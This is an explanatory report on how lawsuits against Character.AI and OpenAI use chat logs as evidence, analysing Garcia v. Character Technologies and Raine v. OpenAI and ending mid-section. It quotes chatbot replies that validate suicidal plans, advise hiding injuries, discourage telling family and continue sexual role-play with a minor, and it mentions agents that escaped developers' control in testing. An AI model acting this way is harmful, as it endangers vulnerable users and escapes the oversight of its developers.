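# Lawsuits and court records as evidence of chatbot misbehavior

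## How private chats reach a court file

Since October 2024, families and injured users in the United States have sued the companies behind two popular chatbots over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blame on the products. Character.AI, made by the start-up Character Technologies, lets users talk with invented personalities. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general assistant used for anything from homework to personal advice. The plaintiffs support their claims with long private conversations, which give outsiders an unusually close view of how a chatbot behaves over weeks or months with a person in distress. However, most of the published passages were chosen by lawyers trying to win a case.

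A chat log, or transcript, is the stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. An excerpt is the part of a log that a party chose to quote in a court filing. So far, the public has read mostly excerpts.

### Routes to the public record

A ChatGPT conversation normally exists in the user's account, which may still be open on a phone or laptop, and on OpenAI's servers. A user who survives can log in, but after a death, relatives have to get into the device, which the police sometimes have. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias to suicide in April 2026. Lebanese security forces examined the boy's devices, and the family went three months without information, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Habib later told a reporter for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI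 Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Relatives can make such a count by reading the chats, but the count does not separate the boy's uses of the words from the chatbot's, and three sessions are a small part of a history that began in 2023.

The family's lawyers then decide what to quote in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and states the plaintiff's allegations. Complaints are ordinarily public from the day they are filed, so reporters usually first see a conversation there. Lawyers can also attach longer excerpts from the log as an exhibit, which at least lets readers check what came before and after a quoted line.

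People who quote chat excerpts from a court ruling may be relying on a selection made by one side's lawyers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a 14-year-old boy's death, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reprinted several of his exchanges with Character.AI in her ruling. She introduced them as examples that the plaintiff, the boy's mother, "specifically highlights" in her complaint.

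The company can also file parts of a log. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of a 16-year-old, OpenAI countered the parents' excerpts by claiming that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI's evidence is also selective, and it helps the defense.

Some plaintiffs never had access to the conversation because someone else held it. To get it, they depend on discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, or on an early court order to produce it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had driven a man's delusions while he stalked her. A San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to supply the man's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

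Discovery can also cover millions of chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that a federal judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymized logs in a copyright case brought by news organizations. OpenAI had wanted to search that sample itself and hand over the conversations it found. The judge refused that arrangement, which would have let OpenAI influence which conversations became evidence. Such orders give the logs to opposing lawyers and their experts. The public sees them only if someone later files them or reads them out in court.

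State attorneys general can demand records before they sue, which private families generally cannot do. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and filed suit on 16 November. His complaint included OpenAI's statement to his office that the company had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The case concerns software agents that broke into other systems, not conversations with distressed users, but a state could obtain chat logs the same way.

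The last route is a trial, where lawyers show the log to a jury in open court and witnesses answer questions about it.

### What a statement weighs at each stage

A complaint is one side's account. The lawyers who sign it must have a reasonable basis for what they write, but no judge or jury has tested it. Plaintiffs who lack direct knowledge often plead "on information and belief", as the mother in *Garcia* did when she suggested that Google engineers had first built the model behind Character.AI. A chat line quoted verbatim deserves more trust than the sentences around it, because the company has its own copy and would challenge a forgery. But even if the quote is accurate, claims about how it affected the person who read it and why the company built a system that produced it are still allegations.

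The defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts), which is a request to end the suit early. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia* that at this stage a court "accepts as true the factual allegations in the complaint" and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. It does not assume that legal conclusions presented as facts are true. In May 2025 the judge granted the motions in that case in part and denied them in part, and the core claims went forward. A headline that a judge has let a chatbot suit proceed therefore doesn't establish what the chatbot did.

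Even lawyers overread such rulings. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the *Garcia* court determined the chatbot to be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense's point of view, treats that question as still open after the ruling. It is safer to say that the judge let the product claims continue on the facts the mother alleged, which leaves a later court free to look at the evidence and disagree.

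If the suit goes forward, the defendant files an answer, a formal reply containing its denials and defenses. California lets defendants meet most complaints with a single general denial, so a defendant that argues about facts in its answer has chosen to do so. OpenAI did this in *Raine*, where it blamed any harm on the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT. An answer is as partisan as a complaint, and its claims are just as untested when it is filed.

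During discovery, witnesses testify under oath in depositions, and companies have to produce internal messages and test results that nobody outside has seen. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases told the court to expect "terabytes of electronically stored data". Little of this enters the court file unless a party attaches it to a motion, often a motion for summary judgment, in which one side argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

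At trial, a party has to show that a log is genuine, and the other side can cross-examine whoever interprets it. There are also limits on selective quotation that don't apply to a complaint. Under the federal rule of completeness, when one party introduces part of a writing, the opponent can require other parts to be included if fairness calls for it, and California has a similar rule for conversations. The jury then decides whether the plaintiff's version is more likely true than not. This standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, but a verdict is the first time neutral people have weighed both sides' selections against each other.

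### Sealing and settlement

Two things can stop this progress from allegation to tested fact. One is sealing, in which a party asks the court to accept a document but keep it from the public. California's court rules presume that records are open, and a judge may seal one only after finding an interest that outweighs public access. Chats about mental illness or sex, or about relatives who are not part of the case, give a judge good reasons to seal. But sealing can leave the quoted lines public in the complaint while closing the full log that would supply their context.

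A settlement can keep much more out of public view. It is a private contract in which the plaintiff drops the suit, usually for money, and the parties often agree to keep the terms confidential. Discovery stops, no witness testifies at trial, and no jury decides what happened. Documents that the lawyers exchanged but never filed may never become public. According to Mondaq, *Garcia* settled before the court reached the merits of the design and warning claims. The complaint is still available to read, but it contains only allegations.

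### How the legal theory picks the quotation

Lawyers quote what helps them prove the elements of a claim, and the elements differ.

Relatives or an estate bring a wrongful death claim when they hold another party's wrongful act or neglect responsible for a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, counts five such claims among eight early ChatGPT suits, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiff has to connect the conversation to the death, so the excerpts tend to come from the final days and from the replies that followed any mention of suicide. They leave out months of ordinary talk that might show how typical those replies were. Four of the five suits also claim that OpenAI violated a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which gives the lawyers a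 further reason to pick the lines that read most like encouragement. The post reprints the plaintiffs' motion with a warning that it is "a partisan presentation".

A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned a product, so every copy has it. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, the plaintiff need only show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Lawyers look for repeated behavior because a defendant can call one terrible reply a fluke. In the memorandum that accompanies the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs list the features they object to, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy". Chat excerpts can illustrate these features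 by showing the chatbot recalling an old confidence, professing affection or agreeing yet again.

Failure to warn means that a company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately tell users about it. The innocent early chats are useful here because they show a user who had no idea of any risk. Relatives' statements can help show that a warning would have changed what happened, which the claim also requires. Habib came close to saying this when he told the press that his son "wouldn't have touched it" had he known of a risk. Most of the remaining proof concerns what the company knew and when, and comes from outside the chat log.

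Plaintiffs often plead several legal theories at once. The complaint in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists separate claims for design defect, failure to warn, negligence, and negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person who is likely to misuse it, which makes relevant anything in the record that should have alerted OpenAI to the user.

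The effect is clearest when two plaintiffs use the same user's conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the second suit duplicated the first, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. Each estate's lawyers need the passages about the person whose death they are suing over.

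Plaintiffs have another reason to focus on features more than on individual sentences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, generally protects online companies from liability for what third parties post, and the First Amendment protects speech. Plaintiffs in suits over social media addiction avoided both defenses by challenging the design of the apps. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge let the verdict stand, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Meta expects to win on appeal. The analysis describes Section 230 as a weaker fit for chatbots, since the model itself generates the disputed text, and predicts that AI companies will rely on the First Amendment instead.

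This strategy is harder to apply to chatbots. A social media plaintiff can point to endless scrolling without quoting a single post, but much of the evidence that a chatbot is badly designed is the text it produced. The lawyer therefore has to quote content to argue that the case is not about content. OpenAI also raises a more basic objection, that ChatGPT is a service and strict product liability applies to products. If the courts agree, the design and warning claims under that doctrine would fail, and plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence, which depends on what OpenAI knew and did.

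### Sycophancy and GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It can arise in training because developers adjust a chatbot partly according to how people rate its answers, and people often like answers that side with them. If a user has a weak business plan, the result may be a bad investment. Plaintiffs argue that the same tendency can be deadly when a user believes that neighbors are spying on him, or that his family would be better off without him. National Law Review describes the charge of "sycophantic design" as a claim that systems optimized to please will tell vulnerable people what they want to hear. An excerpt can show that a chatbot agreed with something false or dangerous, but showing a tendency to agree requires more evidence, such as many conversations or a test of whether it would have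 endorsed the opposite view just as readily.

Most of the conversations in these suits against OpenAI involve GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI issued an update that made the model so flattering that users complained, and withdrew it within days. It traced the problem partly to a change in training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Plaintiffs can fairly cite the episode as proof that OpenAI knew the failure was possible. The episode explains less about the conversations, because many of them ran for months. Plaintiffs also need to show that the ordinary version of GPT-4o was too agreeable, which OpenAI did not concede by withdrawing the update.

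OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to a TechCrunch report that Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites. Outsiders can no longer try the quoted prompts on the model in ChatGPT, which makes the saved logs more valuable. The removal also lets OpenAI respond to new complaints by noting that they involve an older version of ChatGPT, as it did in October 2026 when parents sued over a daughter who had died the day before the removal. The company also called that case "incredibly heartbreaking".

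### The state of the litigation

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve California suits in a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, which places similar cases from different courts before one judge. Five came from Los Angeles County, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raine family and the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. Murphy also froze new discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

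*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who sued in their own states' courts, as Florida had done in June. Four came from private plaintiffs in San Francisco, the Habib family among them, whose lawyers expected to join the coordinated proceeding. The remaining one was a proposed federal class action over children's data.

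By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet and the only source for that number. Adding the nine state suits and the federal case over Soelberg's own death brings the total to a little over forty suits against OpenAI that deal wholly or partly with harm from conversations, though that count could be off by several in either direction. No verdict in any of them was known by then, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still in dispute.

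The older cases against Character.AI have taken a different course. *Garcia* settled, and on 13 October 2026 *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was bankrupt. A US bankruptcy filing ordinarily pauses lawsuits against the company that files, so any family still suing Character.AI may have to wait for discovery, and may never get it.

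## Garcia and the other suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had built chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021 to start the company, and Google rehired both in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google denied any part in the app.

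Garcia gathered the first excerpts herself. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a New York Times Magazine article, describes how she reset the password to her son's iCloud account, opened his Character.AI profile and recovered some of his conversations. She also found a journal in his bedroom. Garcia, who is a lawyer, sent everything to the lawyer who filed the suit. Barron later published further chats. The public has therefore read excerpts that Garcia's lawyers chose from what she could recover, along with the chats Barron added.

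### How Character.AI works

A Character.AI user picks a character to talk to, such as a celebrity, a figure from a TV series or a "therapist", and the company's language model writes that character's lines. The company supplies some characters. Users make others by typing a name, a description and a definition, and they can share the result or keep it private. Some users have based characters on real people. Fortune (2025) reported that Garcia found a character based on her dead son, and that her lawyers then found several more.

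Users can also write a persona for themselves. Sewell called himself Daenero in some chats and Jaeden in others, and the characters addressed him by those names. The conversations read like co-written fan fiction, in which Sewell and the characters narrate kisses and smiles between lines of dialogue. Three dots appear while the model prepares a reply, as they do when a friend is typing. Small print at the bottom of the screen reminds users that everything characters say is made up. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

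This arrangement makes it hard to say who is responsible for a given line. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Garcia's complaint attributes a custom character's behavior mainly to the company's programming and training data, and describes the influence of a user's persona as uncertain. But in a filing of 8 September 2025, which Garcia (2025) gave to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her lawyers wrote that Sewell "created characters" that produced sexual exchanges and messages encouraging suicide. If so, he wrote part of the instructions that those characters followed. The filing doesn't reproduce what he typed, so readers can't tell whether a character's jealousy, for example, came from the model or from his instructions.

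### What the quoted chats show

Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. By the summer of 2023 he was chatting with her almost daily, often in sexual role-play, Barron reports. He wrote that Dany would be his only love, and the character replied with similar affection. Garcia's complaint highlights an exchange in which the character asked him to "stay faithful to me" and to ignore other women. Garcia repeatedly took his phone away, but he logged in from her work computer and Kindle, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*.

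If the excerpts are accurate, the app conducted a romantic and sexual relationship in text with a child, but they show less clearly who led it. Many of the chats that Barron describes opened with Sewell's own fantasies. In one early chat with a teacher character, however, the character turned the scene sexual before he had written anything sexual. That short exchange may be better evidence about the model than hundreds of later messages, because the model was not following his lead.

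Garcia also alleges that the characters passed themselves off as human. According to her complaint, as quoted by TechSpot, the chatbot posed as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". She says many characters insist they are real when users ask. The app did offer characters labeled as therapists, and Sewell used at least two, but the judge noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed they were licensed.

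It is harder to tell whether he believed Daenerys was real. Garcia alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that she was not. His chats can't settle this, since someone playing along with a fiction may type the same words as someone who believes it. His journal is better evidence because he was not writing it for a character. In it, he described Daenerys as someone who loved him and was waiting for him.

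Contrary to the usual account of the case, a Character.AI character referred Sewell to help at least once. In September 2023 he told a character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he might kill himself. According to Barron, the character asked him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand." Two years later Garcia told the senators that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed a human who could help. She seems to have meant the Daenerys character, and her statement may be true of those chats, but it is too broad as a description of everything the app produced. Still, the published chats do not show that the company made sure its other characters would also refer him to help.

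### The last exchange

On 23 February 2024 Sewell's parents took his phone, planning to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to the Daenerys character, "I promise I will come home to you." The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

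Within the story, the exchange is harmless. Sewell was writing as the absent lover of Daenerys, a queen in a distant land, and she would be expected to welcome his return. He might also have meant coming back to the app after five days without his phone, or he might have meant dying. The four published lines fit all three readings.

Garcia believes that when her son wrote about coming home, he meant dying. She told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that he thought "he would be with her after he died". Tech Justice Law, a group that represents the parents, writes that he died immediately after a character told him to come home. Its summary omits that he brought up coming home first and that the character agreed. Character Technologies' lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, treated the chats as fiction. He told the court that they involve "medieval themes" and "are artistic in nature",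 Barron reports. He was arguing that the First Amendment protects the chats, so his remarks are weak evidence of how the company read this exchange.

Both sides could use the older messages. Sewell had been writing about coming home since late 2023, when he apologized to the character for taking so long and the chatbot urged him to hurry. That conversation then returned to romance, so a defense lawyer could cite it as proof that "coming home" was part of the story. In another message, which the judge reprinted, Sewell wrote that he would "keep living and trying to get back to you". At that point, he meant to return to Daenerys by staying alive. But in the same message he called the world he was in cruel, as if he already thought he was living in the wrong one.

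Other chats from that winter make the darker meaning much harder to miss. Sewell told the Daenerys character that he thought about killing himself and suggested that they might die together. A friend who had read those messages would have been alarmed by a sudden promise to come home. It is not known whether the model could still use those messages in February, because a chatbot can use only a limited amount of earlier text when it writes a reply, and the company has not published how much of this conversation the model could use.

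Barron found a pattern in the replies that may be more important than the final exchange. When Sewell used words such as "suicide", the character tried to talk him out of it. When he wrote instead that he was trying to get to her and would see her soon, the character urged him on. Barron's explanation is that a language model predicts likely next words from the words so far. A threat of suicide is usually followed by a plea not to do it, while a lover's promise to return is usually followed by encouragement. The finding depends on one journalist's reading of chats that he has not published in full. Still, anyone with the log could check it, and the product flaw it describes would affect other users too.

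Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had led the engineering of an earlier Google chatbot called Meena, whose team had apparently run into the same difficulty. A former employee on the team told Barron that they could get the bot to respond correctly to an explicit statement about suicide, but that euphemism and metaphor were much harder. The employee spoke anonymously and not under oath. If he is right, engineers who later built Character.AI knew about this kind of failure years before Sewell's death.

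Short quotations can make a chatbot's behavior look better or worse than it was. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) summarizes the suit as alleging that a chatbot asked Sewell if "he had a plan" for suicide. Crisis counselors ask the same question to judge how urgent the danger is, though out of context it sounds like coaching. In the chat that Barron describes, the character asked it while expressing dismay. Garcia's first complaint also alleges that when Sewell doubted his plan would work, the character answered that this was no reason not to go through with it, which no counselor would say. The full conversation would show whether that reply was typical of the character or an exception among many attempts to dissuade him.

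In his last days Sewell wrote in his journal that he would "shift" to Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, and his final entry repeats "I will shift" 29 times. "Reality shifting" is a practice that spread among teenagers online from about 2020. Its followers try to move their minds into a fictional world, often by repeating a sentence. They don't ordinarily mean suicide by it, so the word alone is weak evidence that Sewell did. But together with his talk of dying, the journal supports Garcia's belief that he expected to arrive somewhere.

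Even if Garcia is right about what her son meant, she would still have had to show that the chats caused his death. She came to think that taking his phone had cut him off from someone he loved, and that he was grieving. This fits her claim that the app had made him dependent, but a defense lawyer could also have used it to blame his death on the loss of the phone. The police found other activity on the phone from before his death, and a jury would also have needed to know whether he had already decided to die when he opened the app.

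Sewell also wrote other messages that evening, which the public has not seen. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed statements he made in the minutes before he died, but that she could not read them because Character Technologies claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". In the September 2025 filing, her lawyers called one message, addressed to his chatbot character, "the most significant evidence to date" on causation. The public copy redacts that message and part of what Shazeer said about it at his deposition. People who argue about the "come home" exchange therefore cannot consider the message that the plaintiffs' lawyers thought was stronger evidence.

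Based on what has been published, Sewell was most likely talking about his own death while the model was continuing a love story. This would not clear Character Technologies, because Garcia claims the company should never have offered a 14-year-old a product that could answer him that way.

### Replies that the user could rewrite

Character.AI had a feature that let users edit a character's replies. In October 2024 Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that the company's investigation had found several replies that Sewell had edited to make them explicit. Ruoti said that Sewell had written the most graphic ones himself, but no court tested these claims.

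If the user did edit the chatbot's replies, that weakens a basic assumption about chat logs, that the lines under the machine's name came from the machine. The model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including any altered lines, so a user who makes one reply explicit can push later replies the same way without editing them. Users could also ask for a different version of a reply and keep the one they preferred, so even an unedited log may show the user's favorite out of several attempts.

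The company was best placed to show who wrote each line. If it kept both the original and edited text of each reply, it could compare them, and the plaintiffs could check the result. The plaintiffs put spreadsheets of chat data into the court file, but it is unclear from the unredacted parts of their September 2025 filing whether those spreadsheets mark edits. Without that information, readers should be cautious about using the most explicit lines as evidence of what the model would write unprompted.

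Ruoti's claim concerned only the sexually explicit replies, and he did not say that Sewell had written the answers about coming home or about suicide. The claim is also awkward for the company, which gave a child a tool for writing explicit replies in a character's voice and then had its model continue from them. Testing the app with new accounts can show how the characters behave without a teenager's edits. Garcia's testimony cites a 2025 report on child accounts, *Darling Please Come Back Soon*, for which adult researchers posed as children. But such tests can't recover what the model originally wrote to Sewell.

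### The order of 21 May 2025

Character Technologies and the other defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. They mainly argued that the First Amendment protects what the characters write and that product liability does not apply to Character.AI because it is a service.

Earlier cases favored the first argument. Barron recounts that parents sued the musician Ozzy Osbourne and the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Mortal Kombat* over deaths they blamed on a song or a game, and lost. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said it still had to show that the output is speech. She said the defendants had offered comparisons with video-game characters and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person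 has made an expressive choice when a platform hands a decision to an AI system. Conway concluded that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech.

The judge had only declined to rule in the company's favor so early in the case, which left open whether chatbot outputs are speech. Tech Justice Law nevertheless says she concluded that they lack the human intent needed for speech. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Barron that he sided with the company because he feared giving the government a basis for controlling what AI systems write. The free-speech group FIRE prepared a brief in support of an appeal.

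On the second argument, Conway distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it. She allowed Garcia's product claims to go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not so far as they rested on the ideas in the chats.

Most of the claims survived, including wrongful death, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Google remained in the case on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and that, in any event, it was directed at Sewell, not his mother, who was not present.

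The order did not confirm any facts about the chats, because Conway took her account of Sewell's life from the complaint. When she allowed a claim that Google had received his personal data, she added that discovery "may reveal such to be untrue". She also gave the year of his death as 2025, though he died in 2024.

### The Texas and Colorado suits

In December 2024 two Texas families filed a second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, on behalf of a 17-year-old boy with autism and an 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, the girl had used the app since she was nine and encountered sexualized conversations. Characters on the app allegedly talked to the boy about self-harm and persuaded him that his family did not love him.

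The case became known for an exchange in which the boy complained about his parents' limits on his screen time, and a character answered that it was not surprised when it read about children killing their parents. NPR reported in a headline, which appears in a footnote to testimony before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that the chatbot had "hinted" that he should kill his parents. "Hinted" is fair, since the quoted line expresses sympathy with such children but gives no instruction. The exchange is harder to explain away as fiction than the *Game of Thrones* chats, because the boy was describing a real quarrel with his parents and the character took his side.

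Because he survived, a lawyer could ask him what he had understood by a reply and whether he had edited any, which nobody can ask Sewell. A mother who had sued Character.AI anonymously testified at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in September 2025, and her account closely matches the boy's case. She told the senators that the company had tried to move her claim into arbitration, where an arbitrator would have heard the evidence in private and without a jury, by relying on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15.

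Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued in September 2025, as did two other families with daughters aged 12 to 14. Juliana had confided in a character called Hero. In excerpts that The Washington Post published, she complained that her friends were slow to answer her messages, and Hero sympathized and reminded her that it was always there. When she brought up suicide, it told her not to think that way and said they would "work through this together".

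These replies are kind, and none of them encourages Juliana to die. Her parents allege that the app never pointed her to a crisis service or alerted an adult, and that it kept the conversation going after she disclosed her plans. Confirming that the app never took those steps would require searching the whole log, not just a few excerpts.

### The settlements

Garcia's case was due for trial in November 2026. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google told the Florida court that they had agreed in principle to settle, as CNN and other outlets reported. The agreements also covered the families' suits in Texas, Colorado and New York, including *A.F.* and the Peralta case. The parties did not disclose the terms.

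The settlements came during discovery, which was to run until May 2026. After Conway's ruling, Garcia's lawyers had added more detail to the complaint about the app's technical design and Google's role, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). They had taken testimony from both founders, and Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents. The public can read only fragments of this evidence, in filings with much of the testimony blacked out.

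One dispute shows how much those fragments leave out. The plaintiffs said Shazeer had left Google to escape its safety checks. In a sworn declaration, he denied founding the company for that purpose and said he had wanted to advance the AI industry. His deposition might show which version is closer to the truth, but his answers about Google's safety concerns are redacted. Barron also reports that Meena's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the chatbot should handle suicidal users, and then joined the founders at Character.AI. The memo, which has not become public, could have shown a jury what the company's engineers knew about the risk when they released the app.

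The largest gaps in the chat evidence are Sewell's complete log, any record of which replies he edited, and the message his parents' lawyers thought most important. Garcia had asked Congress to stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold children's data from their parents. Whether the settlement allowed her to read her son's last words has not been made public.

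## Raine v. OpenAI: what the complaint quotes and counts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his devices. Unlike Megan Garcia, they could read their son's last messages to a chatbot before they sued. They filed their *Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

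About a dozen of the complaint's 39 pages retell the conversations with ChatGPT. The Washington Post noted in December 2025 that the full chats were not public, in a passage reproduced on a blog by Currier (2025). Readers therefore depend on the excerpts the family's lawyers quoted, and no court has tested what the lawyers say about them.

### From homework to the last night

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he asked about California's rules for teenage drivers. He also asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine. The complaint quotes several of these questions but none of the answers, so readers can't compare ChatGPT's later tone with its tone when nothing was wrong.

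Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing after his dog and grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. When he asked which philosophy matched his view that life has no meaning, ChatGPT named absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. The lawyers object that ChatGPT did not suggest that he see a mental health professional at this stage.

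In December Adam told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and had no reason to be ashamed, and then that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The complaint's introduction quotes only the part about the escape hatch. By January he was asking about methods, and the lawyers allege that ChatGPT answered in detail. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

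Between 22 March and 4 April he described four suicide attempts to ChatGPT and twice sent photographs of his injuries. On 6 April he and ChatGPT discussed his plans in language that the lawyers say romanticized death. On his last night, according to the complaint, ChatGPT advised him on taking alcohol from his parents without waking them. At 4:33 a.m. he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT commented on them. His mother found him a few hours later.

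The complaint gives two dates for one of the most damaging exchanges. Adam said he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The introduction places this exchange five days before his death, but the later narrative places it on 10 April, the day before he died. The introduction also says that ChatGPT offered to write the first draft, but in the quoted reply it offered to help with the letter or to keep him company while he wrote. The offer is alarming in either version, but the date matters to a claim that the conversation caused his death.

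### Four kinds of reply

ChatGPT validates despair in many of the quoted replies. According to the complaint, when Adam said that life was meaningless, ChatGPT answered, "[t]hat mindset makes sense in its own dark way." In April he said he wanted to wait until the first day of school, see whether anything changed, and then end his life. The reply began, "That makes complete sense." The April reply is better evidence of sycophancy, because the lawyers quote the message that prompted it and ChatGPT was agreeing with a plan rather than only accepting that he felt hopeless.

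In other replies, ChatGPT claimed to understand Adam as nobody else did. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam chose to show. It added, "But me? I've seen it all", and ended with "Still listening. Still your friend." ChatGPT also knew only what Adam chose to type or upload, so this flattering comparison was false. The lawyers give no date for this exchange, and it doesn't reappear in their chronological account. In another exchange, on 24 March, Adam wrote that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT told him, "You're not invisible to me."

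Three days later Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him that keeping such feelings from her was "okay—and honestly wise", at least for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

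This may be the worst exchange in the complaint, because Adam was asking to be stopped. ChatGPT told a boy in danger to put a dangerous object away, which a defense lawyer could call ordinary safety advice. That reading is hard to accept because ChatGPT's next sentence offers the chat in place of the person who might have walked in. The lawyers cut some words between the two sentences, though, and those words would be in the log. They also write that ChatGPT urged him not to tell "anybody else", which goes further than the messages they quote. In the same conversation, ChatGPT said that if he wanted to talk to someone in real life, "we can think through who might be safest". It then offered to keep the matter between the two of them.

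ChatGPT also continued the conversation after signs of an emergency. When Adam reported his second attempt, it said it was sorry and promised, "I'm not going anywhere." He sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether people would notice, and ChatGPT advised him on hiding it. When he said he would do it one of these days, it replied, "I won't try to talk you out of your feelings."

A crisis counselor would also stay in the conversation, so ChatGPT's promise to stay proves little. Its advice on hiding an injury is much harder to defend. A counselor would have urged Adam Raine to get help at once, and the quoted lines don't. But in quoting the reply to his second attempt, the lawyers cut text just before the offer to stay, and that text could have included a referral.

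### Where the complaint concedes that ChatGPT offered help

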